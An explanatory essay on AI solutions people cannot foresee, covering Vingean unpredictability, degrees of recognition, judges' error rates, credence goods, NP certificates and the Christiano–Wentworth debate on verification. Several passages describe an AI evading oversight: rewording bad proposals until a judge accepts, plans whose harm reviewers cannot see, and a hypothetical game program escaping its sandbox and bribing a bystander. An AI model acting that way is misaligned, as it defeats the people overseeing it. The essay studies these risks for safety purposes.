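# Recognizing AI Solutions That People Could Not Have Foreseen

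## Why it matters whether AI solutions can be anticipated

People who give a problem to an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually know what result they want but often have little idea how the system will reach it. The system may produce an *unanticipated solution*, meaning one that they did not predict and could not have produced themselves with the time and knowledge they had. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) opens with a 1960 quotation from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saying that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". This is considered a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing harm, because one ordinary way to make sure that a machine is safe is to work out in advance what it will do. If people cannot do that, it matters a good deal whether they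 can still judge a solution once they have it.

### Generation and verification

Solving a problem involves two jobs, which can be split between people or between a person and a machine. *Generation* is finding or constructing a solution. *Verification* is establishing whether a proposed solution is good, using any evidence that comes with it.

A student housing example in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* shows how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check one. Four hundred students want places in a dormitory that holds one hundred, and the dean has given the organizer a list of pairs of students who must not both get in. If a colleague proposes a hundred names, the organizer can check them by looking up each of the 4,950 possible pairs on the dean's list, which is tedious by hand but trivial for a computer. To find a suitable hundred by trying every selection, a computer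 would have to go through roughly 10<sup>96</sup> of them, far more than there are atoms in the known universe, and no computer will ever do that. A cleverer method may exist (nobody has proved that it doesn't), but the organizer doesn't need it to check the proposal. The organizer can check the names without knowing how the colleague chose them, even if the organizer would never have thought of that selection.

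Jan Leike, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. His example is sport, where it is much easier to tell who is winning and who is playing well than it is to play well. But evaluation can also be harder than generation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose in a few seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for a general population. The organizer can check the dormitory proposal using only what is in it, while checking the diet requires evidence of what happens to the people who follow it.

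### Why a stronger player's moves are hard to predict

The best-known reason to expect unanticipated solutions from very capable systems is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once tried something close to it. The editor John Campbell returned the story with a letter, which Vinge quotes in a passage at the top of Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who could write the thoughts of a much cleverer character would have to be that clever already.

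Chess makes the argument sharper. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Suppose that someone could predict each of Deep Blue's moves. That person could sit down at a board, work out in every position what Deep Blue would play there, and play it. The person would then be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. So a programmer who builds a machine that plays better than any human gives up the ability to foresee its exact moves. This is *Vingean unpredictability*. Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI alignment, generalizes it in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*: where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. ("Agent" here means any person or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.)

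Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the same idea as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only prediction that is right every time. A club chess player will often guess a grandmaster's next move, especially when it is an obvious recapture. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently", and he grants that people may still do better than chance.

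A reader's comment on Arbital's page raises a different difficulty, which is that anyone could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact move. This is true, and it is why the principle includes the proviso "without machine aid". The proviso makes little difference in practice. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the 1997 machine searched between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than three years to reproduce one second of that search. Vingean unpredictability concerns what people can foresee with the resources they have, and so does the definition of an unanticipated solution.

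### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

People can often predict the outcome an AI will reach even when they cannot foresee how it will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence*, published on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did much to develop these ideas, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The visitor cannot tell at each intersection whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the streets. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to the chess program Stockfish 17, which can easily be predicted to win even though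 its moves are hard to predict.

How easily people can forecast the outcome depends on the gap in playing strength. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program at about 3700 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, against a human record of 2882. That lead implies odds of about 100 to 1 in the program's favor. Deep Blue had no such lead in 1997. Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of the match, and he still expected one going into the last game. He knew what he had built the machine to achieve, but even the people who understood Deep Blue best could not forecast the outcome as confidently as people now do with chess engines.

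Confidence in an agent's skill also changes what a surprise means. Arbital shows this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer considered very unlikely, the move is probably poor, and the observer's prospects improve. The same move from Deep Blue is probably stronger than it looks, and the observer's prospects get worse, because Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that move's expected value to be higher than that of every other legal move, including the one the observer thought best.

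The inference is sound only if the move came out of the search, and Kasparov may have drawn it from a move that didn't. According to one of Deep Blue's designers, whose account appears in The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, a glitch in the first game stopped the computer from selecting one of the moves it had analyzed, and it made a random move instead. Kasparov took the move for a deeper strategy. He won that game, but the move reportedly shook him so badly that he played too cautiously afterward. If the story is right, he credited Deep Blue with a move that RandomBlue could have made. An unexpected move is some evidence of a good idea only if a strong player chose it, and the board alone may not show whether that happened.

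### Surprise from a system that is not smarter

Vingean unpredictability is one way an agent can be *cognitively uncontainable*, meaning that humans cannot conceive of all the strategies it might use. This usually happens because the agent is smarter than the people trying to anticipate it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also describes how a program that is less competent than a human overall may find unexpected strategies by searching a part of the option space that humans handle badly. An engineer, for instance, may consider only a few sensible shapes for a design, out of habit and training. A crude program that tries thousands of odd shapes may find one that works and surprises the engineer, even though the engineer understands the problem far better. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this pattern.

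Such cases also show that "smarter" is an imprecise word. Stockfish beats every human player, yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that it does not understand the game better than all humans in all situations. In his proof, Yampolskiy treats intelligence as a single quantity that one party has more of. Real systems are strong in some situations and weak in others, so people may foresee some of a very strong system's choices and still be surprised by a weak system.

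An agent that can only play tic-tac-toe is containable, because a human can master the game and even a perfect player can get no more than a draw from an opponent who knows the basic strategies. As a caution, Arbital offers a deliberately wild story in which the tic-tac-toe program makes its transistors work as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human opponent in the face. People can list every move on the board but not everything a physical computer might do to its surroundings, so the guarantee holds only as long as the program can do nothing except make moves in the game. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if people who were told its exact strategies would still not expect them to work without learning further facts.

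### Predicting a solution and recognizing it

People have the most to gain from a powerful AI system when it finds solutions that they could not find themselves. They will not have foreseen those solutions, and they may be unable to vet them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Such a system would search options that people do not consider. Its plans would rest on facts about the world that it had worked out and they had not, and would play out in a world that nobody fully understands. Its operators would have to approve or reject a plan whose results they could not trace, and a disastrous plan might look to them much like a good one.

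This worry contains two claims. Yudkowsky makes both, but they need different support. The first is that people cannot predict the solution before the system produces it, which the chess argument supports directly. The second is that they cannot tell whether the solution is good when it appears. The chess argument does not show this, because someone who could never have found Deep Blue's move may still see its point when the computer plays it, or ten moves later when the position has collapsed.

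*Recognition* means telling good solutions from bad ones. It requires less of people than prediction does. Anyone who can work out a good solution in advance, and knows why it is good, will also recognize it when someone else presents it. But people can also recognize solutions they could not have predicted, as when the dormitory organizer confirms a list that no one in the office could have drawn up. Prediction here means prediction by reasoning, since a clerk who has seen a leaked copy of a plan can predict it word for word without knowing whether it is any good. Recognition requires even less if people can wait to see how the solution turns out, although for a dangerous plan that may be too late.

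Recognizing a good solution demands less than foreseeing it, but can still be hard. It requires a *judge*, the person or group who must decide whether a solution is good, using limited knowledge, time and equipment. The judge must reject bad solutions as well as accept good ones, because approving every proposal does not involve recognizing anything. A judge may also see that a design is clever without knowing whether it is good. In an example from Arbital, people find an alien machine and notice its superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently and that a capable engineer put them there, but not what the electricity was for. People reviewing an AI system's plan might likewise see every sign of competence and still not know whether they wanted the result.

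If people must be able to predict an AI system's solutions before they can use it safely, they can't use AI for the problems they are unable to solve themselves. If they only need to recognize good solutions, they can accept help from a system whose answers they would never have thought of, provided they can reject bad answers before those do serious harm.

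## Degrees of recognition: on sight, after explanation, after use, or never

People can tell a good answer from a bad one much sooner in some cases than in others. The dormitory organizer can check a list of names before anyone moves in, while someone who buys a secondhand car may have to drive it for a month. One way to order solutions is by how much information a judge needs to tell whether they are good.

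| Degree | What the judge needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Nothing beyond the problem | A chess player expects an obvious recapture |
| Producible with more time | Longer to think | A player would have found the winning move in an hour but had a minute |
| Recognized on inspection | The solution itself | The organizer checks the hundred names against the dean's list |
| Recognized after explanation | The solution and the facts it relies on | An engineer explains why an odd-looking bridge will stand |
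| Recognized after use | The results | A driver finds that the repaired car starts |
| Never recognized | More than the judge will ever have | The driver never learns whether the car needed all the new parts |

The first two degrees describe what people can do before they see a solution, and the other four describe what they can do once they have it. A move that the chess player would have found in an hour is still unanticipated if the player had only a minute. A judge who can recognize a solution at one degree can usually recognize it at the later ones too.

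### The medieval air conditioner

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between these degrees with a medieval person who wants a cooler house. Arbital sets the scene in the eleventh century, and *AGI Ruin*, his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, sets it in the thirteenth. The medieval observer understands the problem and can suggest sensible answers to it, such as building somewhere cooler or running cold river water through the house. The observer will not suggest an air conditioner. More time to think wouldn't help, because the observer lacks facts, and thinking about houses and rivers will not supply them. (People did get there in the end, but they spent much of the time between doing experiments, which is a way of acquiring facts.)

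Now someone hands the observer an exact drawing of an air conditioner, which pumps a fluid around a closed loop of pipe. Indoors, the fluid evaporates at low pressure and takes heat from the room. An electric compressor then squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives up its heat there and turns back into liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure drops and it becomes cold, and the cycle repeats. The drawing shows the pipes, the compressor and the valve, but not the physical laws that make one end of the loop cold. If nobody runs the machine or explains it, as Arbital stipulates, the observer would not recognize the design as a smart solution on sight. An observer who happened to dream of the same blueprint would have no reason to build it either.

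Next, a teacher explains the physics. The teacher can start with evaporation, since the observer has felt wet skin turn cold in the wind, and can let the observer feel the barrel of a pump grow warm as the air inside is compressed. Electricity would take longer to explain. Eventually the observer could look at the drawing again and see why the air should come out cold. This is recognition after explanation, and it happens before anybody switches the machine on.

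Suppose instead that the teacher never arrives and someone plugs the machine in. The observer feels cold air and knows that the machine cools the room. This is recognition after use. It requires no physics, but the observer learns only that the machine worked in one room on one afternoon. Someone who had learned the physics could also work out that the machine must put the heat somewhere and that it will stop when the electricity does. Owners of single-hose portable air conditioners can feel cold air too, yet people still argue about how good those machines are.

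A chimpanzee in the same room would also feel the cold, although no teacher could explain the compressor to it. It can recognize the machine's merit after use, but never after explanation. If that merit were something the chimpanzee could not feel, such as a low electricity bill, the chimpanzee would never recognize it.

### What strong uncontainability leaves open

Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it has winning strategies that people can't predict, produce or recognize on sight. People may still recognize those strategies after explanation or use. The medieval observer meets the definition by not recognizing the solution from the drawing, but may still recognize it after a course in physics or a minute in front of the machine.

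The gap in this example is also one of knowledge. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brains as people in the twenty-first, so an agent can be strongly uncontainable to its judges without being more intelligent than they are. It only has to know something relevant that they don't, which they can sometimes be taught.

Whether a future AI system would be strongly uncontainable to people today depends on how much they still don't know about the domain in which it acts. Much about human psychology is plausibly still unknown. The MIRI essay cites optical illusions, hypnosis, mania and the afterimages left by strong stimuli as signs that people understand their own minds poorly, and concludes that someone could watch a strategy for manipulating a person succeed and not see why. People today probably don't know all the laws of nature either, since earlier generations didn't.

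There is reason to think that some domains, such as chemistry, are different. Chemists have precisely measured how elements react and know the molecular physics behind the reactions, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent will not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. There is similar but weaker evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, since it would make the lack of any sign of visitors from elsewhere in the galaxy even harder to explain. The same agent might therefore be strongly uncontainable when persuading people but much less so when mixing chemicals.

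### Two meanings of "after the fact"

Someone who says they can recognize a good solution "after the fact" may mean that they can do so once they have inspected it or heard it explained, or only once it has been used. A judge who can tell before the solution is used can stop a bad one from doing any harm, but a judge who has to wait until afterward can only limit the damage and choose differently next time.

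For many purposes, choosing differently next time is good enough. A household that dislikes its new air conditioner can send it back. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI essay that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for making powerful AI safe would work. But he objects that some errors allow no retry because nobody survives them. A much smaller mistake can also be irreversible for the person it happens to, as when a patient learns after an operation that the surgeon removed the healthy kidney.

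A judge can sometimes get early evidence from use by trying a solution on a small scale. The medieval villagers could run one air conditioner in an empty barn for a week before allowing one in a house. This trial is itself a use of the machine, but it puts only the barn at risk. The villagers would still miss a fault that takes ten years to appear or a problem that arises only when every house has an air conditioner. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people can learn many things from AI systems too weak to kill them, but he expects many of the problems of superintelligent systems to arise naturally only once the systems are already dangerous.

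### How much a judge's approval is worth

A judge must also reject bad solutions, so the number of good ones accepted is a poor measure of recognition. Suppose an AI system offers 100 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The judge then accepts 9 good proposals and 27 bad ones, so three quarters of the accepted proposals are bad.

| Judge | Good accepted (of 10) | Bad accepted (of 90) | Share of accepted that are good |
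|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Accepts 90% of good, 30% of bad | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Accepts 100% of good, 30% of bad | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| Accepts 90% of good, 3% of bad | 9 | 2.7 on average | 77% |

Catching the last good proposal barely changes the share of accepted proposals that are good. Cutting the rate of false acceptance from 30% to 3% raises that share to about 77%, because bad proposals outnumber good ones nine to one and account for most of the judge's mistakes.

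The general rule is easiest to see with odds. Let *a* be the fraction of good proposals that the judge accepts and *f* the fraction of bad ones. Then:

odds that an accepted proposal is good = odds that any proposal is good × (*a* / *f*)

The odds start at 1 to 9. For the first judge, *a*/*f* = 0.9/0.3 = 3, so approval raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of one in four. For the stricter judge, *a*/*f* = 30, so approval raises them to 30 to 9. If *a* and *f* are equal, approval leaves the odds unchanged, however carefully the judge seems to deliberate.

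The share of proposals that are good matters as much as the choice of judge. If only 1 proposal in 100 is good, fewer than a quarter of the proposals the stricter judge accepts will be good. If 90 in 100 are good, the lax judge does very well, accepting 81 good proposals and only 3 bad ones, although 3 is too many if any one of them could do irreversible harm. The calculation assumes that bad proposals fool the judge at a steady rate, but a proposer who keeps rewording a bad proposal until the judge accepts it will raise that rate.

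A second judge can help, but only if they don't simply repeat the first judge's mistakes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, analyzes when agreement between judges adds evidence. Suppose that a second judge, who also accepts 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, reviews the 36 that the first judge accepted. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the second will accept about 8 good proposals and 8 bad ones, raising the share of good ones from a quarter to a half. If the second judge copies the first, the share stays at a quarter.

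Partial copying can have the same effect. Goldman considers someone who follows another's opinion only some of the time, but is equally likely to do so whether it is true or false. A second judge who endorsed 80% of the first judge's choices in this way would leave about 7 good proposals and 22 bad ones, so about a quarter would still be good. The second opinion is useful only if the second judge is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Ten reviewers who all learned what to look for from the same teacher may therefore add much less than their number suggests.

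### What buyers can and cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can tell how good they are. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between *search qualities*, which a buyer can determine by inspection before buying, and *experience qualities*, which a buyer cannot determine that way. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence* goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. The three classes correspond roughly to recognition on inspection, recognition after use and no recognition, at least by the buyer.

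Economists use "credence good" in two senses (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011). In the first, buyers can see the benefit but not whether they got what they needed. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with tuna that is supposed to be caught without harming dolphins.

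A can of tuna has all three kinds of quality. The buyer can read the weight on the label, learn the taste by eating it, and never find out whether catching the tuna harmed dolphins. The can as a whole therefore doesn't belong at one point on the scale. An AI system's design for a factory might similarly have a cost that managers can check in the plans, an output they can measure in the first month, and a fire risk they can't judge from the plans or the output.

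Good and bad results can also both mislead the buyer. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early. The new ones work exactly as they would if the old ones had been faulty, so the good result doesn't show that the repair was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the pain doesn't show that the dentist neglected it. According to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the customer's worry remains even after the repair is finished and paid for.

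The economists' classes have no equivalent of recognition after explanation, probably because in a market the explanation usually comes from the seller, who has an interest in what the buyer believes. Nelson argues that buyers can trust an advertisement roughly as far as they can check it or punish the seller for it. They can believe that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy, because a firm that sold something else under that description would lose its repeat customers. But they learn nothing from the claim that it is the *most soothing* remedy, since the producers would have a reason to say so even if it were the least soothing. The medieval observer has the same problem with the teacher, because a fraud could lecture just as confidently about a cabinet that cools the air with trapped moonlight. The explanation helps because the observer can test parts of it, such as by touching the pump.

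An explainer's interests can affect even an honest explanation. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The drug companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so the figures don't prove bias in the research, but they give a reader who cannot check the studies a reason to ask who sponsored them.

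Buyers who can't judge what they need may not benefit much from seeing what they received. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each seller learned whether a buyer needed a high-quality or a low-quality product, then chose which to supply and what to charge, while the buyer knew only the prices in advance. Standard theory predicted that either of two rules would make the market efficient. Under *liability*, the seller had to provide enough quality to solve the buyer's problem. Under *verifiability*, the seller had to charge the price that matched the quality provided, because the buyer could see that quality, though not whether they had needed it. Liability had a crucial effect, while verifiability had at most a minor one.

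### The same solution before different judges

Goldman's best-known example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. For an ordinary person in 2000, this statement was *esoteric*, meaning that it belonged to a field of expertise and the person could not tell whether it was true. It will become *exoteric* on that day, because anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see the eclipse. Goldman's point is that whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position, which changes with time. An astronomer can check the prediction today by repeating the calculation, but a layperson who dies before 2130 will never be able to check it.

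The novice can wait for the eclipse without risk, because predictions don't affect whether it happens. But when a doctor recommends an operation, the patient finds out whether the recommendation was good by having the operation. Goldman also considers cases like this, including a broken air-conditioning system. An untrained person can't say which treatment will repair it, but can see it start working again after a technician applies one. The novice then knows that the technician was right, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked.

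If the technician keeps being right, the novice may have reason to trust the next answer before anyone has tried it. Goldman argues that a long record of success is evidence of special knowledge, especially where a lucky guess is unlikely. For example, a doctor who picks a medicine that works has chosen from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon chose from an indefinite number of possible sequences of steps. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom the proven experts trained or vouch for.

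Trusting an expert with a good record is different from recognizing that the answer is right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assessing the issue oneself and assessing how reliable the experts are. A novice who relies on an expert's record is assessing reliability, and would be just as confident on the one occasion when the expert was wrong. The novice also has to be able to score the record correctly. If the novice checks only whether the cars start, a mechanic who always replaces too many parts will have a perfect record. Often there is no record to consult. Goldman says this of jurors, who cannot investigate the past performance of expert witnesses.

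Some evidence suggests that people who are better able to judge a service get better treatment. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, report that in the Swiss canton of Ticino the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. They take this to suggest that surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who know more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because doctors' families may differ from other families in ways that affect their need for surgery. They also describe a field experiment with taxis in Athens, which gives firmer support because the researchers controlled what the drivers thought their passengers knew. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best routes on significantly longer detours. A visitor might never have discovered a detour that a local could have recognized during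 the ride.

A field of researchers can sometimes judge what no individual can, because it can compare many cases. The owner of a repaired car has only one car and cannot find out how it would have run with the old parts. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. An owner who read this would have good reason to distrust mechanics, but still wouldn't know whether their own repair had been needed.

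Time makes a similar difference in Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Someone who eats nothing else and lives to ninety cannot tell whether the diet helped. A research team might be able to tell if it followed thousands of people for decades, some on the diet and some not. Its findings would be reliable enough to guide later generations, but would come too late for many of the participants.

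## Why checking a solution can be easier than finding it

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. Even if they came across it, how would they know it was what they were looking for? The question applies to every unanticipated solution. If it had no answer, the dormitory organizer could confirm a colleague's list of names only by having already worked out the same list. Plato's answer was that learning is remembering, so people recognize the solution because in some sense they already knew it.

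Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a simpler answer to the paradox. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had used it to argue that people must rely on *tacit knowledge*, which they have but can't put into words. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed with an earlier critic that Polanyi's version rests on a false premise, "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem", and explained why it is false. People can know what they are looking for by having a test that a solution must pass, but still have no method for producing one. Someone who buys an old suitcase with a four-digit lock knows they are looking for the code that opens it, and can test any code by trying the catch. They still have a problem, because there are 10,000 possible codes. When the catch opens, they recognize the right code even though they had never seen it before.

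In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described how people pose a problem by describing the state they want, and solve it by finding a process that leads there. This helps them recognize a solution only if they have a test for that state, and only once they can apply it. A medieval observer could tell whether a house was cool, but couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool one.

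### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists have defined the idea of a test precisely. One example is the question of whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone who knows no shortcuts can divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and will find no factor until the 23rd division, by 83, which gives exactly 97. But someone who is told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, which is extra information supplied with an answer (here "yes") that lets a judge confirm the answer quickly.

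With a number this small, the certificate saves a few minutes, but the saving grows rapidly with the length of the number. Recovering two 300-digit primes from their product by trial division would take more than 10<sup>296</sup> divisions. Multiplying the two primes by the method taught in school to check the answer takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

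NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure *V* such that, for every instance *x* of the problem:

the answer for *x* is "yes" if and only if some certificate *c* makes *V*(*x*, *c*) accept

Here *x* might be the number 8,051 and *c* the pair 83 and 97. The certificate must be reasonably short, and *V* must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square or cube. The words "only if" mean that when the true answer is "no", *V* must reject every certificate, however cleverly someone constructs it.

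The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a judge who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. For yes-or-no questions, checking is therefore never much harder than solving. The P versus NP question is whether checking is ever much easier. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

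The example of 8,051 also suggests why it is so difficult to prove that P ≠ NP. The number equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always factors into a sum times a difference, here (90 + 7) × (90 − 7). Anyone who notices this gets 97 × 83 without doing any division, so the 23 divisions measured how hard the problem was by only one method. To prove that P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that, for at least one problem in NP, no method is fast enough, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

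Checking is easier than finding only when the judge has an exact criterion and a certificate. The criterion for factoring 8,051 is exact because the product of the proposed factors either is 8,051 or isn't. If a colleague says that it factors but doesn't give the factors, the judge has to start dividing. The definition also guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. If a colleague tells the dormitory organizer that no suitable hundred students exist, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always let the organizer confirm it. The claim that a plan contains no flaw is of the same kind.

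### What a weak judge can learn by asking questions

A judge who can ask questions can check more claims than a judge who only receives a certificate. In an *interactive proof*, a judge with limited computing power questions a much more powerful *prover*, choosing some of the questions at random. Suppose a wine merchant claims that two wines taste different, but the judge can't tell them apart. The judge goes into another room, flips a coin to choose one of the wines, pours a glass and asks the merchant which it is. A merchant who can taste the difference will always be right. If the wines were identical, the merchant could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be confident that the wines differ, even without being able to taste the difference.

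Computer scientists use the same method to check that two networks are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. Nobody knows a short certificate for this claim that works in every case. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the general method lets a judge limited to polynomial time, by questioning a powerful enough prover, check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer would take. This covers everything in NP and, as far as anyone knows, many more problems.

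The judge still needs an exact question. Twenty correct answers show that the wines differ, but not which one is better. There is also a small chance that the answers were all lucky guesses, which the judge can make as small as they like by pouring more glasses.

### Christiano's claim about research and development

All of this concerns problems that somebody has stated exactly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a broader claim about research and development, where he thinks checking is much easier than finding in almost every field. He was responding to Yudkowsky's argument that people could not vet the plans of a powerful AI system. When a reader asked for examples from different fields, Christiano gave several:

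- It is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one. Even a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it.
- It is easier to confirm that someone has written good software than to write it, if the judge can use the program, hear clear explanations of how it works and ask for good tests.
- It is easier to see that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains what physicists have observed than to invent either theory.
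- It is much easier to tell that someone has built a good graphics chip or quantum computer than to build one, especially if the judge can run experiments on it.

He thinks the same is true of less exact subjects such as philosophy, though he expects people to disagree more about those.

The examples are persuasive, but in most of them the judge has considerable help. Christiano says that people judging a machine learning paper usually need more than the paper itself, such as the code or an independent replication. The software judge gets explanations and tests, and the judge of the quantum computer can switch it on. In the terms used earlier, these are cases of recognition after explanation or after use, so they give less support to the idea that people could recognize a good plan just by inspecting it.

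John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces most of their differences about AI to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate work and expect to get what they wanted, and Wentworth says this is why Christiano expects AI to go well mostly through people delegating alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth expects delegated work to go wrong in ways that the person delegating it doesn't notice. He sees almost no chance that Christiano is right about checking in general, but a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment research anyway.

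### A program that halts

Wentworth's best-known counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since even a beginner can write a program that prints "hello" and finishes. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine this for every program. Even some short programs are very hard to judge. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether it ever stops, a judge would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been working on since 1742.

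The obvious reply is to demand a certificate. Someone who writes a halting program normally knows why it halts and can tell the judge, perhaps by pointing out that it contains no loops, or that its only loop counts down from ten. Similarly, someone can make 8,051, a product of two primes, in one step by multiplying 83 by 97, while a judge who sees only the result may need 23 divisions to find the factors. But the person who made it already knows the factors and can share them. In both cases, the judge's job was hard because the maker withheld something they knew.

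The judge can also reject any solution that isn't clearly correct and ask for another. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches high. To assess a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the judge would need a very precise instrument and would have to decide where the top of a pile is. The judge can ask for a taller pile instead, and the builder can easily make one twelve inches high. Likewise, a judge who wants a program that halts can reject one that halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

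Sending unclear cases back means rejecting some good solutions, but this is often worth it. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 proposals are good, a cautious judge might accept only half of the good ones and no more than 1% of the bad ones. The judge would then accept 5 good proposals and, on average, at most 0.9 bad ones, so at least about 85% of the accepted proposals would be good. The policy works less well when most of the good solutions are unclear. Under this policy, the medieval observer would send back the drawing of the air conditioner and accept the plan to build somewhere cooler. People who ask an AI system for help because they have run out of ideas may find that the clearest proposals are ones they could have thought of themselves.

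The rule also fails when a bad proposal looks clearly right. A programmer could write a program that seems certain to halt but runs forever because of a hidden trick. Defenders of the general claim answer that someone else could point out the trick, and the judge would then see it easily. That often happens, but it can take years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, even though they could read the whole proof and had the strictest criterion in any subject. Percy Heawood then found the mistake, which others could follow once he had explained it.

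Another, more basic objection to the halting example is that it compares jobs on different problems. The programmer can write any program that halts, while the judge must deal with whatever program arrives. In a fair comparison, both would start from the same program, and one would have to find out whether it halts while the other checked a proof that it does. Checking is then easier again, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line but may search forever without finding one.

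This objection corrects the mathematics but doesn't remove the practical difficulty. A person who makes something can stay within the part of a subject they understand, but a judge has to assess whatever they are given. A reader's comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives this as the reason why writing code can be easier than checking someone else's. People who have to accept work from strangers often limit what they will take. Many websites, for example, don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format that allows little more than bold text and links, even though this also excludes some useful pages.

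### Problems with no exact criterion

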